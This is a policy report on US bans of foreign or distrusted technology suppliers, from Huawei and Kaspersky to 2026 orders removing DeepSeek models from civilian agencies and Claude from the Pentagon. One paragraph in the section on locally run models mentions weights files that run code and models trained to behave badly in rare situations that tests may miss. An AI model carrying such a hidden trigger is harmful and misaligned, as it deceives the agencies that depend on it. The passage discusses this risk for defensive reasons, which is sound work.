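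The FCC has proposed requiring a bill of materials, a signed list of a device's hardware and software parts that states who made each one and where. It estimates the cost at up to $10,000 per hardware product and less than $5,000 per existing software program. That is cheap if the lists are accurate, but a maker that lies about its factory could also lie about its parts. The FCC would at least have more statements to check against other companies' records.

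### Is a model harder to trace than a radio?

The two House committees argue that the history of Huawei is repeating itself with AI, in a form that is harder to reverse. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees say that tracing these derived models is "far harder than locating a piece of equipment" and that replacing them "can take months of work".

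The claim about tracing is mostly right. A foreign radio has to cross a border and needs FCC authorization before anyone can sell it. Anyone can copy an open-weight model without either step, and the original holder still has it. Further training also changes the weights, so a derived model's digital fingerprint no longer matches its base model's.

But the committees compare the models that are hardest to trace with the equipment that is easiest to trace. A Huawei radio on a rural tower is easy to find, but a HiSilicon chip inside another company's dashboard camera is not. Aventura sold relabeled Chinese equipment for years before the Air Force noticed. A software company can identify an unaltered open-weight model by its fingerprint, much as a carrier reads a serial number, and could declare the model if it had a reason to. Tracing a model gets harder with each company between the people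 who chose it and the agency that uses it, and with each round of further training.

The argument about replacement is weaker. Months of work is a short time compared with rip and replace, and the cost is also likely to be lower. Approved estimates for rip and replace average roughly $40 million per project. If replacing a model took five engineers six months, and each engineer cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $500,000, about one-eightieth as much. Replacement would be cheaper still for a vendor that reaches its model through a gateway, because it can request a different model in minutes and most of the remaining work is testing that the product still performs well. A vendor that has trained the old model on its own data would have to repeat the training, which could cost considerably more.

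The national cost could still be large. At $500,000 each, 10,000 replacements would cost $5 billion, about as much as rip and replace. The committees found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track, so nobody knows whether 10,000 is too high or too low an estimate.

Because an AI model is cheaper to replace than a radio, its removal is also less permanent. A carrier that has scrapped its Huawei radios would have to buy new ones and send a crew up the tower to install them. A software vendor can restore a banned model by changing one setting, and might do so if the approved model is slower or costs more. The approved radio will probably still be on the tower a year later, but an agency that has confirmed a model's removal would have to check again within days.

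## The Kaspersky ban and the exclusion orders that followed

Rural carriers could list their Huawei radios because they had bought them under the Huawei name. Software from Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, was harder to list because Kaspersky also licensed its code to other companies, which built it into firewalls, routers and security products sold under their own names. When the US government decided to remove Kaspersky's software in 2017, it faced the problem of nested vendors, where one seller's product relies on another's. Most AI products also rely on other vendors' products in this way.

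### What the 2017 directive required

On September 13, 2017, Acting Secretary of Homeland Security Elaine Duke signed a binding operational directive on Kaspersky products, a cybersecurity order that most federal agencies must obey. In *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*, Manfra (2017), an assistant secretary at the department, told Congress that the department acted because some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law could compel the company to help, and antivirus software has broad access to the files on a computer. Manfra had no conclusive evidence that anyone had used Kaspersky to steal from civilian agencies, but the directive did not depend on such evidence because it was a rule about the supplier.

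*BOD 17-01*, published by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, set three deadlines. By day 30, October 13, each agency had to search its information systems, including those that contractors ran for it, and report which Kaspersky products it had found, on how many devices, and how it had searched. By day 60, it had to submit a removal plan with a timeline, proposed replacements and costs. On day 90, December 12, it had to start carrying out the plan, and then report progress every 30 days until the software was gone.

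Requiring agencies to describe their search was a good idea because it let Homeland Security judge whether an agency that reported finding nothing had looked properly. A contractor that answers "no" under Section 889 doesn't have to explain how it searched.

Before its software was removed, Kaspersky contested the decision and offered to let the government inspect its source code. Manfra told Congress that this was "not sufficient". An inspection would have covered the code only as it stood that day, and antivirus software updates constantly.

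### What agencies found, and what they could leave out

By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had complied, and 15% (about 15 agencies) had found Kaspersky software, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). Most of them had received it in a larger package of security products rather than buying it directly, according to Nextgov's report from the same hearing, *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017). The six agencies that missed the deadline were very small and needed help with scanning.

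Part of the government had known about the risk for years. An intelligence assessment circulated in 2014, and large departments mostly avoided Kaspersky from about then. The Defense Department may have started removing it as early as 2012. Smaller agencies, whose buyers could not see classified information, kept buying packages that contained it. The directive reached these agencies about three years after the assessment, although no supplier had concealed anything.

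The 15% figure leaves out an important category because the directive "does not address Kaspersky code embedded in the products of other companies". An agency had to report a Kaspersky antivirus program bundled with other software, but not a firewall whose maker had built in Kaspersky's scanning code. Officials knew this category was large. Nextgov's *DHS bans Kaspersky from federal systems* (2017) noted that few agencies used Kaspersky on its own, but that its products were embedded in computers, mobile devices and routers across the government. Purchase records would not have revealed this embedded code either. Federal databases showed only a few hundred thousand dollars in purchases from Kaspersky, according to Reuters reporting in Firstpost's *Cybersecurity concerns lead Trump administration to order the removal of Kaspersky products*.

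Homeland Security had one check that didn't rely on the agencies' own reports. Its sensors on government networks looked for computers contacting Kaspersky's internet addresses. This would be much less useful for AI models. When a vendor runs the model, the agency's computers contact only the vendor, and an open-weight model that the vendor has downloaded can run without connecting to its developer.

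### The statutory ban

In December 2017 Congress went further with section 1634 of that year's defense authorization act, which banned federal use, from October 1, 2018, of any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The ban therefore covered products Kaspersky had helped develop, even if another company sold them. The definition now in the *FAR Overhaul* covers any product with a component that uses software Kaspersky partly developed, so it includes a router with a single Kaspersky module. Similar wording in a rule on AI would probably cover models derived from a banned developer's base model, since that developer did part of the work.

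*Federal Acquisition Regulation; Use of Products and Services of Kaspersky Lab* (2018), an interim rule from DoD, GSA, and NASA, applied the ban to federal contracts starting July 16, 2018. The rule was published a month earlier and took effect two and a half months before the deadline. Kaspersky sued, arguing that the statute was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, according to Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

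Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products was much harder to find than to ban. Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators in May 2018 that many third-party providers "weren't even aware" their products contained it, The Washington Times (2018) reported. Perhaps the best public guide was the marketing on Kaspersky's own website, which listed scores of technology partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and the network equipment makers D-Link and Allied Telesis, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks*. By the time the article appeared, Kaspersky was sending American visitors to a copy of the page without the list.

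Even the full list would only have given officials a starting point. Juniper Networks, another partner, said its older products had not shipped with Kaspersky and that customers had to choose to activate it. Officials ended up looking for Russian code even in smartphone chips. Two congressional sources told The Daily Beast they were unsure whether Homeland Security kept data on which third-party products contained Kaspersky code.

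Congress provided no money for replacements. Federal News Network reported that agencies had already had to pay for the 2017 removals themselves. Removing an antivirus program means uninstalling it and buying another license, but removing embedded code can mean replacing a working router. An agency that searched thoroughly could therefore face a bill it had no budget for, so it had much the same reason not to look as a contractor has under Section 889. The removal plans included cost estimates, but the government does not seem to have published a total.

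It is also unclear how complete the removal was. In May 2018 Senator Jeanne Shaheen said that all agencies had complied with the directive, which excluded embedded code. The same month, an official told The Daily Beast that the wider purge would take "way longer than a year", though the deadline was less than five months away. GSA began keyword searches in November 2018 and found Kaspersky antivirus still for sale in the government's catalog. Nobody seems to have published a count of the embedded code that remained.

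In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and cybersecurity products in the United States. The ban also covers integrating its software into other companies' products, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This has an advantage over asking every agency and contractor to search for the software, because it puts the duty on Kaspersky, which knows who its licensees are. But Kaspersky is in Moscow, where American investigators can't easily check its records.

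### A council recommends and three officials decide

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, signed on December 21, 2018, created a standing procedure for excluding risky suppliers, so that Congress would not have to pass a statute for each one. In its final rule, the Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) described the government's earlier efforts as "ad hoc" and carried out by individual agencies or small groups of them.

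An official from OMB chairs the council. The other members come from GSA, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The council can open a case on a member's referral, at the written request of an agency head, or on credible information from anyone, including a competitor. It considers factors such as foreign control, the product's access to data, and the security of embedded and bundled software, but foreign ownership alone can't justify an order.

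If the council recommends an order, it must explain why milder measures would not be enough. It then notifies the company, which has 30 days to respond. The notice gives the council's criteria and as much of the evidence as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The council may withdraw its recommendation after reading the response. One commenter on the rule asked the council to tell prime contractors when it recommended action against one of their subcontractors. The council refused, partly because the recommendation might never lead to an order. A prime contractor can therefore keep buying from a supplier without knowing that the council has recommended an order against it.

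The recommendation goes to three officials, who each decide whether to issue an order.

| Official | Systems an order can cover |
|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies |
| Secretary of Defense | The Defense Department and most national security systems |
| Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence agencies, and systems holding sensitive compartmented information, which is classified intelligence under special access controls |

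An exclusion order bars a company or product from federal purchases, and a removal order requires agencies to take a product off their systems. Either order can apply to suppliers at any tier. The Act covers "cloud computing services of all types", so an order could name a hosted AI model as well as installed software. (The government has since removed DeepSeek's models from civilian agencies and Anthropic's Claude from the Pentagon.) An agency that cannot operate without the product may ask the issuing official for an exception.

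After learning of the order, the company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The court sees the recommendation, the company's response and the material the official relied on. Commenters had asked for hearings and discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. The council rejected both as too slow and expensive.

### What a contractor has to do

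FAR clause 52.204-30, *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), prohibits the contractor from supplying a banned product or using one in performing the contract. Defense Department contracts are subject by default to the Secretary of Defense's orders, and other contracts are subject to Homeland Security's.

The contractor searches SAM.gov for the phrase "FASCSA order" (FASCSA is the Act's initials) to find existing orders, and must search again at least every three months during the contract. If a new order could affect its supply chain, it makes a reasonable inquiry, with the same limits as under Section 889.

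A contractor that finds a banned product, or hears of one from a subcontractor at any tier, has three business days to report the product's name, brand, model number, and vendor. Within another 10 business days, it must describe what it did to keep the product out and what more it will do. The second report is more useful because it would show whether the contractor had ever asked its suppliers about banned products.

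The clause flows down to all subcontracts, including those for commercial products. In the hypothetical benefits assistant case, it should apply to the software vendor, the gateway and the host. Subcontractors have to search SAM.gov, but only the prime contractor has to repeat the search every quarter, and it may not know the names of the companies at the bottom of the chain.

A new order doesn't bind an existing contract until the agency modifies the contract. The *FAR Overhaul* gives the contracting officer up to six months to modify it after the office that needs the product decides on the change. An officer who misses that deadline must record why. If an order appears on SAM.gov the day after a contractor's quarterly check, three months could pass before the contractor sees it, and the inquiry that follows has no deadline. If the agency acts only on the contractor's report, a banned product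 could stay in use for nine months or more without anyone violating the clause. A removal order can require the agency to act sooner, but the agency must first know it has the product.

The rule now appears in two clauses. Clause 52.204-30 is still in the published FAR, but agencies that have adopted the FAR rewrite use clause 52.240-91, which combines the rule with the Kaspersky ban, Section 889 and other prohibitions. GSA switched in November 2025, and the Defense Department followed on February 1, 2026, under its *Class Deviation*.

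A rule proposed in June 2026 would change the numbering again. It would also set a single 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under the proposal, a company would certify compliance with several of the bans by submitting an offer, unless it disclosed a problem. This would eliminate much of the form-filling that dominated the cost estimate for Section 889, but employees would no longer have to read and answer a question about banned suppliers.

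### Acronis and the years without a public order

The first public order named Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The Director of National Intelligence's office issued it as both an exclusion and a removal order, covering all products and services from Acronis and its affiliates, with no end date. The order applied only to intelligence agencies and to systems holding sensitive compartmented information, so most civilian contracts would have been unaffected. But GSA announced on September 18, 2025, that it would also apply the order to its schedule contracts, Inside Government Contracts reported. GSA also removed Acronis products from its shopping site.

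The order became public almost seven years after the Act. The government does not seem to have explained the delay, but rulemaking accounts for most of it. The council issued its interim rule in September 2020 and its final rule in August 2021. The contract clause took effect only on December 4, 2023, almost five years after the Act, under an interim rule from DoD, GSA, and NASA (2023). Before then, an order could have bound agencies, but there was no standard clause to apply it to their contractors.

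Congress had also continued to ban suppliers by statute, including TikTok in 2022 and certain foreign drone makers in 2023. This may have left the council with fewer urgent cases.

There may also have been earlier orders that the public never saw. The officials can keep an order secret, and the council rejected a request for a public list of banned companies and products. *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the Acronis order the first ever. Outsiders can know only that it was the first public one, which is how Inside Government Contracts describes it.

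According to Morgan Lewis, the Acronis order took effect on July 11, 2025, but did not appear on SAM.gov until September 18. During those ten weeks, a contractor could have searched the site as the clause requires and not found the order.

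## The 2026 order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order against DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, under the same Act as the Acronis order. DeepSeek runs a chatbot app and an API on its own servers, and also publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. An agency can therefore use a DeepSeek model without dealing with the company. The order includes a phrase meant to cover such use, but the phrase is hard to interpret.

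### What the order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, listed as released on July 24, 2026. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the order at length. The order applies to federal civilian agencies but exempts their national security systems and systems holding sensitive compartmented information, which the Act leaves to other officials. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

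Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on its technology, from their systems. According to Bot Mutiny, the purchase ban names only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. A Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026), says the purchase ban also covers third-party services. The Reuters reading makes more sense, because under the narrower one an agency could lawfully buy a product that it would have to remove immediately.

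Most of the stated reasons concern data. Homeland Security wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has extensive authority to access private companies' infrastructure. People who open accounts on DeepSeek's service give it personal information, and prompts from government employees or vendors could reveal sensitive data. The department also cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Only one reason clearly applies when another company runs the model: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

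An agency that needs a DeepSeek product can request an exception in writing within 60 days after the order is issued. It has to give a compelling justification, such as harm to a mission-critical function, and describe any alternative safeguards. CISA approves or rejects the request. Until removal is complete, the order encourages but doesn't require agencies to monitor network traffic, keep more logs and control outgoing data.

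Agencies must remove the products "immediately" unless they seek an exception. That is realistic for an app on an employee's phone, but not for a model the agency doesn't know it has. The Kaspersky directive required agencies to search first and report how they had searched. Bot Mutiny describes no such requirement in the DeepSeek order. CISA would learn about a DeepSeek product from an exception request, but an agency would send one only if it had already found the product.

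### Eighty-seven days before publication

Homeland Security filed the order for publication on October 19, 87 days after its listed release date, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). The order appeared in the Federal Register the next day as notice 2026-21447. The Acronis order had taken ten weeks to become public.

If the 60 days for exceptions ran from July 24, they ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the filing. The notice does not specify how to count them. Agencies presumably received the order in July, since Reuters described it as a memo to them, but their vendors could not read it in the Federal Register until October. Often only the vendor knows which model its product uses. It may also be the only one that can say how long a replacement would take, which an agency would want in an exception request.

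The delay also let the problem grow, because a software company choosing a base model in August could have picked DeepSeek's without knowing that its civilian agency customers would have to remove the product.

Secrecy could have had one advantage, which was getting honest answers from vendors. A vendor that didn't know about the ban had no reason to hide which models it used, so it would probably have told the truth if an agency had asked in August. There is no public sign that any agency did.

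### Earlier bans covered devices and networks

Many agencies had blocked DeepSeek's chatbot soon after it became popular in January 2025. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* (June 2025) lists NASA, the Navy and the departments of Commerce and Energy among them. The Pentagon blocked it after some employees had used it. The Transportation Department at first had trouble finding all the web addresses it needed to block. A former official said the Treasury's existing supply-chain controls would have kept DeepSeek out.

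States acted just as quickly. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek by executive action, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order covered state devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state-run wireless network. The Montana Department of Justice (2025) banned DeepSeek from its own phones and computers, noting that Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had blocked it on government devices and Italy had blocked it nationwide.

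A device or network ban is fairly easy to check because the agency controls the device or network. But that check won't reveal a vendor that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

Some of the proposed laws had the same gap. S. 765, a Senate bill, covered the DeepSeek app and any successor app or service from High-Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company that High-Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes a similar provision for national security systems in the intelligence agencies. The Energy Department's guidance goes further and expressly bans downloadable weights on department devices, equipment bought with its funds and anything connected to its networks, according to the University of Idaho's *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo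 August 2025* (2025).

| Rule | What it names | DeepSeek's weights on an American vendor's server | A model derived from those weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill S. 765 | The app, and successors from High-Flyer or its companies | Not covered | Not covered |
| Intelligence agencies' provision | The app, or any successor app or service | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Energy Department guidance | DeepSeek's language model and related products, including open weights | Covered if the server has one of the listed links to the department | Unclear |
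| Homeland Security order | DeepSeek's products, and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Almost certainly covered | Probably covered |

### What does "developed using DeepSeek implementations" mean?

The Homeland Security order's broad wording closes the gap, but it is ambiguous. "Developed using" could refer to a model inside the product or to one that someone used as a tool while making it. "Implementation" could mean a running copy of a DeepSeek model, the published weights, or software that DeepSeek wrote. Bot Mutiny describes the order at length but defines neither term.

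After the earlier Acronis order, an article in the National Law Review said contractors were "left to speculate" about what counted as prohibited "use" of a banned product. It advised them to check whether the order applied to their work, then search for Acronis products they sold or used. That advice is harder to follow for DeepSeek, because contractors must first decide what counts as a third-party implementation. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called such implementations a "major tracking challenge".

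The order covers DeepSeek's own app as a DeepSeek product, so the phrase doesn't matter here. The agency can find the app in a list of installed software or in a log of connections to DeepSeek's servers. Using it breaks both the supplier rule and the origin rule.

Suppose an American host runs DeepSeek's unaltered weights, and a software vendor uses them in a tool that searches documents. A strict reader could object that the tool runs on DeepSeek's model but was not "developed" with it. That objection probably fails, because the tool could not work without the model and the weights are DeepSeek's product. The host can confirm that the weights are DeepSeek's by comparing its file's fingerprint with that of the published weights. If the vendor uses a gateway, the replies it has saved may include the model's name. The agency has none of this evidence unless its contract lets it ask for it.

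**A derived model.** The phrase fits a model that someone made by retraining DeepSeek's weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published one called R1 1776, which it had retrained to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. The name doesn't mention DeepSeek. Perplexity disclosed the base model, but a company that wanted to keep quiet about it could have chosen any name. (The coding tool Cursor released a model whose base it had not disclosed, and a user found it.)

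It is less clear how far the phrase extends. A compressed copy of DeepSeek's model is still essentially the same model, but a merged model might get only a small part of its weights from DeepSeek, and another company might then retrain it several times. The best evidence of a model's origin is a training record showing which weights the developer started with. Someone who has both models' weights can also compare them, because weights often remain much closer to the original after further training than chance would explain. An agency that sees only the outputs would have to rely on black-box tests, which give weaker evidence.

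The phrase could cover a model trained on answers generated by DeepSeek's model, a technique called distillation. The new model contains none of DeepSeek's weights, but its developer used a running DeepSeek model to make it. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it released versions of Meta's Llama trained on answers from its R1 model. Those versions are DeepSeek products, but if an American company had made identical models, whether they were legal would depend on the phrase alone.

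A broad reading here would soon become unworkable. People post AI-written text on the web, and developers train new models on text collected from the web. If DeepSeek had generated 1 billion of the 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) used to train a model, DeepSeek's share would be 0.01%. If even that share made a model noncompliant, agencies might have few recent models left to buy, and developers could not tell which ones complied.

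Testing a product's outputs would not settle the matter either. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published an advisory on what they called malicious distillation. As Bot Mutiny summarizes it, DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American frontier models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If a product answers much as DeepSeek does, the resemblance alone can't show whether its developer trained it on DeepSeek's outputs or on outputs from the same American model that DeepSeek copied.

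The advisory appeared 46 days after the order's listed date, and the order does not cite it. The advisory also complicates a broad definition of "derivative". If training on another model's outputs makes a product derivative, DeepSeek's models are partly American, and a rule on origin would have to specify which source models count.

**Software written with DeepSeek's help.** A programmer might ask DeepSeek's chatbot to write one function for a payroll program. The phrase, read literally, may fit this case better than any other, because the vendor developed its product using a running DeepSeek model. But the finished program contains no model and sends nothing to China. The main risk is a security flaw in the code, which a reviewer can look for without knowing who wrote it. The evidence of DeepSeek's use would be chat logs or bills. The vendor might have neither if the programmer used a personal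 account, so a reasonable inquiry would probably find nothing.

Homeland Security probably did not intend to ban the payroll program, but a cautious contractor can't be sure. Under a broad reading, the order could require an agency to remove software that poses none of the dangers the order describes.

### A definition that a vendor could check

A narrower rule could cover any product that runs weights DeepSeek published or modified versions of those weights. A vendor could often use its training records to show compliance, and the payroll program would be legal. However, the rule would not cover a separate model that a company trained on DeepSeek's outputs, even if it reproduced much of DeepSeek's behavior. Lawmakers could also limit how much of a model's training data may come from DeepSeek, but an outsider could not check that limit without the developer's records.

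The wording of the older bans would not solve the problem either. Section 889 covers a "substantial or essential component", which would leave the payroll program out of the ban. But if the starting weights count as an essential component, that wording would cover every model derived from DeepSeek's, however much its developer had retrained it. The Kaspersky statute covers products that the company developed "in whole or in part", which would also cover a merged model with very little of DeepSeek in it.

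The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill proposed in Congress in June 2025, would create a registry of AI systems from foreign adversaries and a process for removing systems from it. Contractors could then look up a name instead of interpreting a phrase. But a derived model with a new name would not appear in the registry until someone traced it to the original model. Tracing it would take the same training records and weight comparisons as applying the narrower rule.

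All of these definitions depend on someone below the prime contractor keeping honest records. The narrower rule is easier to follow because a developer should know which weights it started from, whereas even a careful company may not know whether anyone used DeepSeek while making the model, as a broader rule would require.

### Does a locally run model send data to China?

The main argument against a broad ban is that a model running on an American server sends no data to its maker. It can run without an internet connection, and a Chinese official who demanded DeepSeek's records would learn nothing about an agency's use of the model. Homeland Security seems to accept part of this argument, since its warning about account data concerns "DeepSeek-hosted instances".

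The argument addresses the concerns about data, which make up most of the order's reasoning, but not the warning about malware and other vulnerabilities. Some file formats for weights can carry code that runs when someone loads the file, though safer formats exist. A developer could also train a model to behave badly in rare situations. The risk is greater if the model can send email or browse the web, because the agency has then given it a way to send data out. Blocking outside connections would prevent most leaks, but not biased summaries or insecure code.

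Testing can reduce these risks, but the two House committees warned in their November 2026 report that Chinese models' behavior and security can differ from other models' "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", in the House Homeland Security Committee's words. If that is right, an agency can't clear a DeepSeek model by testing alone. But the same doubt applies to any model whose training the agency can't inspect, including American ones, so the case for banning DeepSeek in particular rests on who trained the model and which government can pressure that company.

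The Energy Department's 2025 ban allowed conditional exceptions for AI research at the national laboratories. Alder reported in *Department of Energy national labs studied DeepSeek, and ‘positives’ may be approved* that the labs had examined DeepSeek's technology and that the department might approve some of what they liked. Research under such an exception is easier to supervise than a commercial product because the researchers know which model they are running and can isolate it.

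A former government official raised a different objection, telling FedScoop that DeepSeek was already restricted and that employees who had used it may have had good reasons. The official thought Congress would do better to give federal workers access to better AI tools, so that they had no need for "worse Chinese models". That might keep employees off the app, but it would do less to keep vendors from using DeepSeek, because they choose models partly on price and may not tell the agency which one they chose.

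Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said China would protect its companies' rights, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. Neither the notice nor TechCrunch's story includes a reply from DeepSeek.

### What the House committees found

Since April 2026, the House committees on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party had been investigating the wider question of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They looked at the models' origins, training data and possible unauthorized distillation, and at how companies obtain the models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

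The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. They read the companies' written answers and internal evaluations of models. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics.

The committees sensibly went directly to companies that choose models. But the investigation took seven months and the report names only three companies it questioned, so it couldn't count Chinese models across the economy. The committees' finding that the models are widespread but "hard to track" also doesn't measure what federal agencies have bought, because the press release describes the subject as companies' consumer platforms.

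The House Homeland Security Committee also explained that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The committees found no American open-weight alternative that was competitive on both price and performance. A ban therefore costs vendors money even when switching is technically simple, and gives some of them a reason not to mention what they use.

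In one of the report's examples, someone broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No procurement rule could have prevented this, because removing DeepSeek from every bank's software would not have stopped an attacker who had downloaded the model.

The committees grouped their recommendations under five headings, including building an American alternative and sharing information about threats. Another is "Know What Is Running". Agencies would need to know what is running in their software before they could carry out the DeepSeek order.

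### How many products did agencies remove?

No one seems to have published the number of federal products that contained DeepSeek's models, the number that agencies removed, or the total cost. The best available evidence predates the order by more than a year and concerns employees, not vendors. The Agriculture Department told FedScoop in June 2025 that it had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January and had blocked it. The department did not say whether anyone had tried before the block began on January 28.

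White House staff in the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer had also asked a number of agencies whether they were using DeepSeek, in what FedScoop called a "very informal review". A former White House official said nothing significant came of it. One source had heard nothing from the office about DeepSeek.

These results suggest that few federal employees were using the app. They provide almost no information about DeepSeek models inside purchased software. An agency asked about "using DeepSeek" could truthfully answer no while a vendor sent the agency's documents to a DeepSeek model on an American server. Even the formal search for Kaspersky had left out embedded code.

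Each agency could get a better count by asking its prime contractors which models their products run, which base models those came from and who hosts them. The contractors could ask their suppliers the same questions, and agencies could then compare the answers with one another and with hosts' records.

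## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its systems

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude, a family of language models from the American company Anthropic, within 180 days. It did not have to search for Claude first, as civilian agencies must with DeepSeek's models, because it had tested and approved Claude itself. Some of the removal work was still unfinished in September.

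The order was based on the supplier. Claude became noncompliant because the department no longer trusted the company that made it, even though the model is American and its behavior had not changed.

### How Claude reached the military

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. By February 2026, Claude was the only AI model of its kind on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*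 (2026).

The vendors were nested, but the chain was unusually open because everyone in it knew which model was being used. Anthropic delivered each model to the department or to a prime contractor. Cloud companies and the department then ran security tests and gave the model prompts that resembled real tasks, comparing its answers with those of people and with baseline results. The department approved the model for use only after this testing.

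Anthropic's terms of use, which the platform companies had accepted, also applied along the chain. They barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so.

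Hegseth then signed a formal determination on March 3 that Claude was a supply chain risk, and Anthropic received the notice a day later. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. The California court dates that order March 5.

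### Hours for a chatbot, months for Maven

Some civilian agencies cut off Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. The Pentagon needed more than six months.

| Where people used Claude | What the agency did | Days after February 27 |
|---|---|---|
| USAi, GSA's AI platform for agencies | Announced the suspension of all Anthropic models | 0 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access | 0 |
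| Treasury Department | Ended access on its own systems | About 7 |
| Pentagon's classified systems | Moved about 90% of the work to other models | 195 |

Removing a model from software that depends on it takes longer than blocking a chatbot, which an agency can do without finding a replacement. The agency also may not know what the software needs. The Department of Health and Human Services, which was also disabling Claude, told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department apparently didn't have a full list of the work that relied on the model.

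Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of its classified AI workloads had moved off Anthropic, that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day period had ended on September 2, so finishing on September 30 would have taken 208 days.

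Michael's statement is weak evidence that Claude had been removed from Maven. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the ban, so he had a stake in the removal going well. It is also unclear whether the 90% figure refers to systems, users or tasks.

Changing the model itself was probably the quickest part. "It's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones," a source close to Palantir said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that Palantir had built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A different model can organize its answer to the same prompt differently, and the next step in the software may not be able to read it. Someone has to rerun each workflow with the new model and rewrite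 the prompts that fail. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026) reported that on March 12, nine days after Hegseth's determination, Palantir's chief executive still described its products as "integrated with Anthropic".

Any replacement also had to pass the department's security tests and evaluations. Approval can take far longer than the tests. Anthropic had received its clearance for classified work only after 18 months of vetting, and its authorizations for unclassified government cloud systems were separate. In February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had models on the military's unclassified systems but none on the classified ones. The Pentagon therefore had to bring in a new supplier while removing the old one, which a senior official had conceded to Axios would be massively disruptive.

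Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of who made it. A department with a second approved model could switch faster, but it would have a harder time keeping track of which model handled each task.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published the cost of replacing Claude. Its 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, but that figure capped payments for Claude and is little guide to the cost of removing it. Contractors bore some of that cost. Their trade associations told the California court that members had to reengineer products to keep their military contracts.

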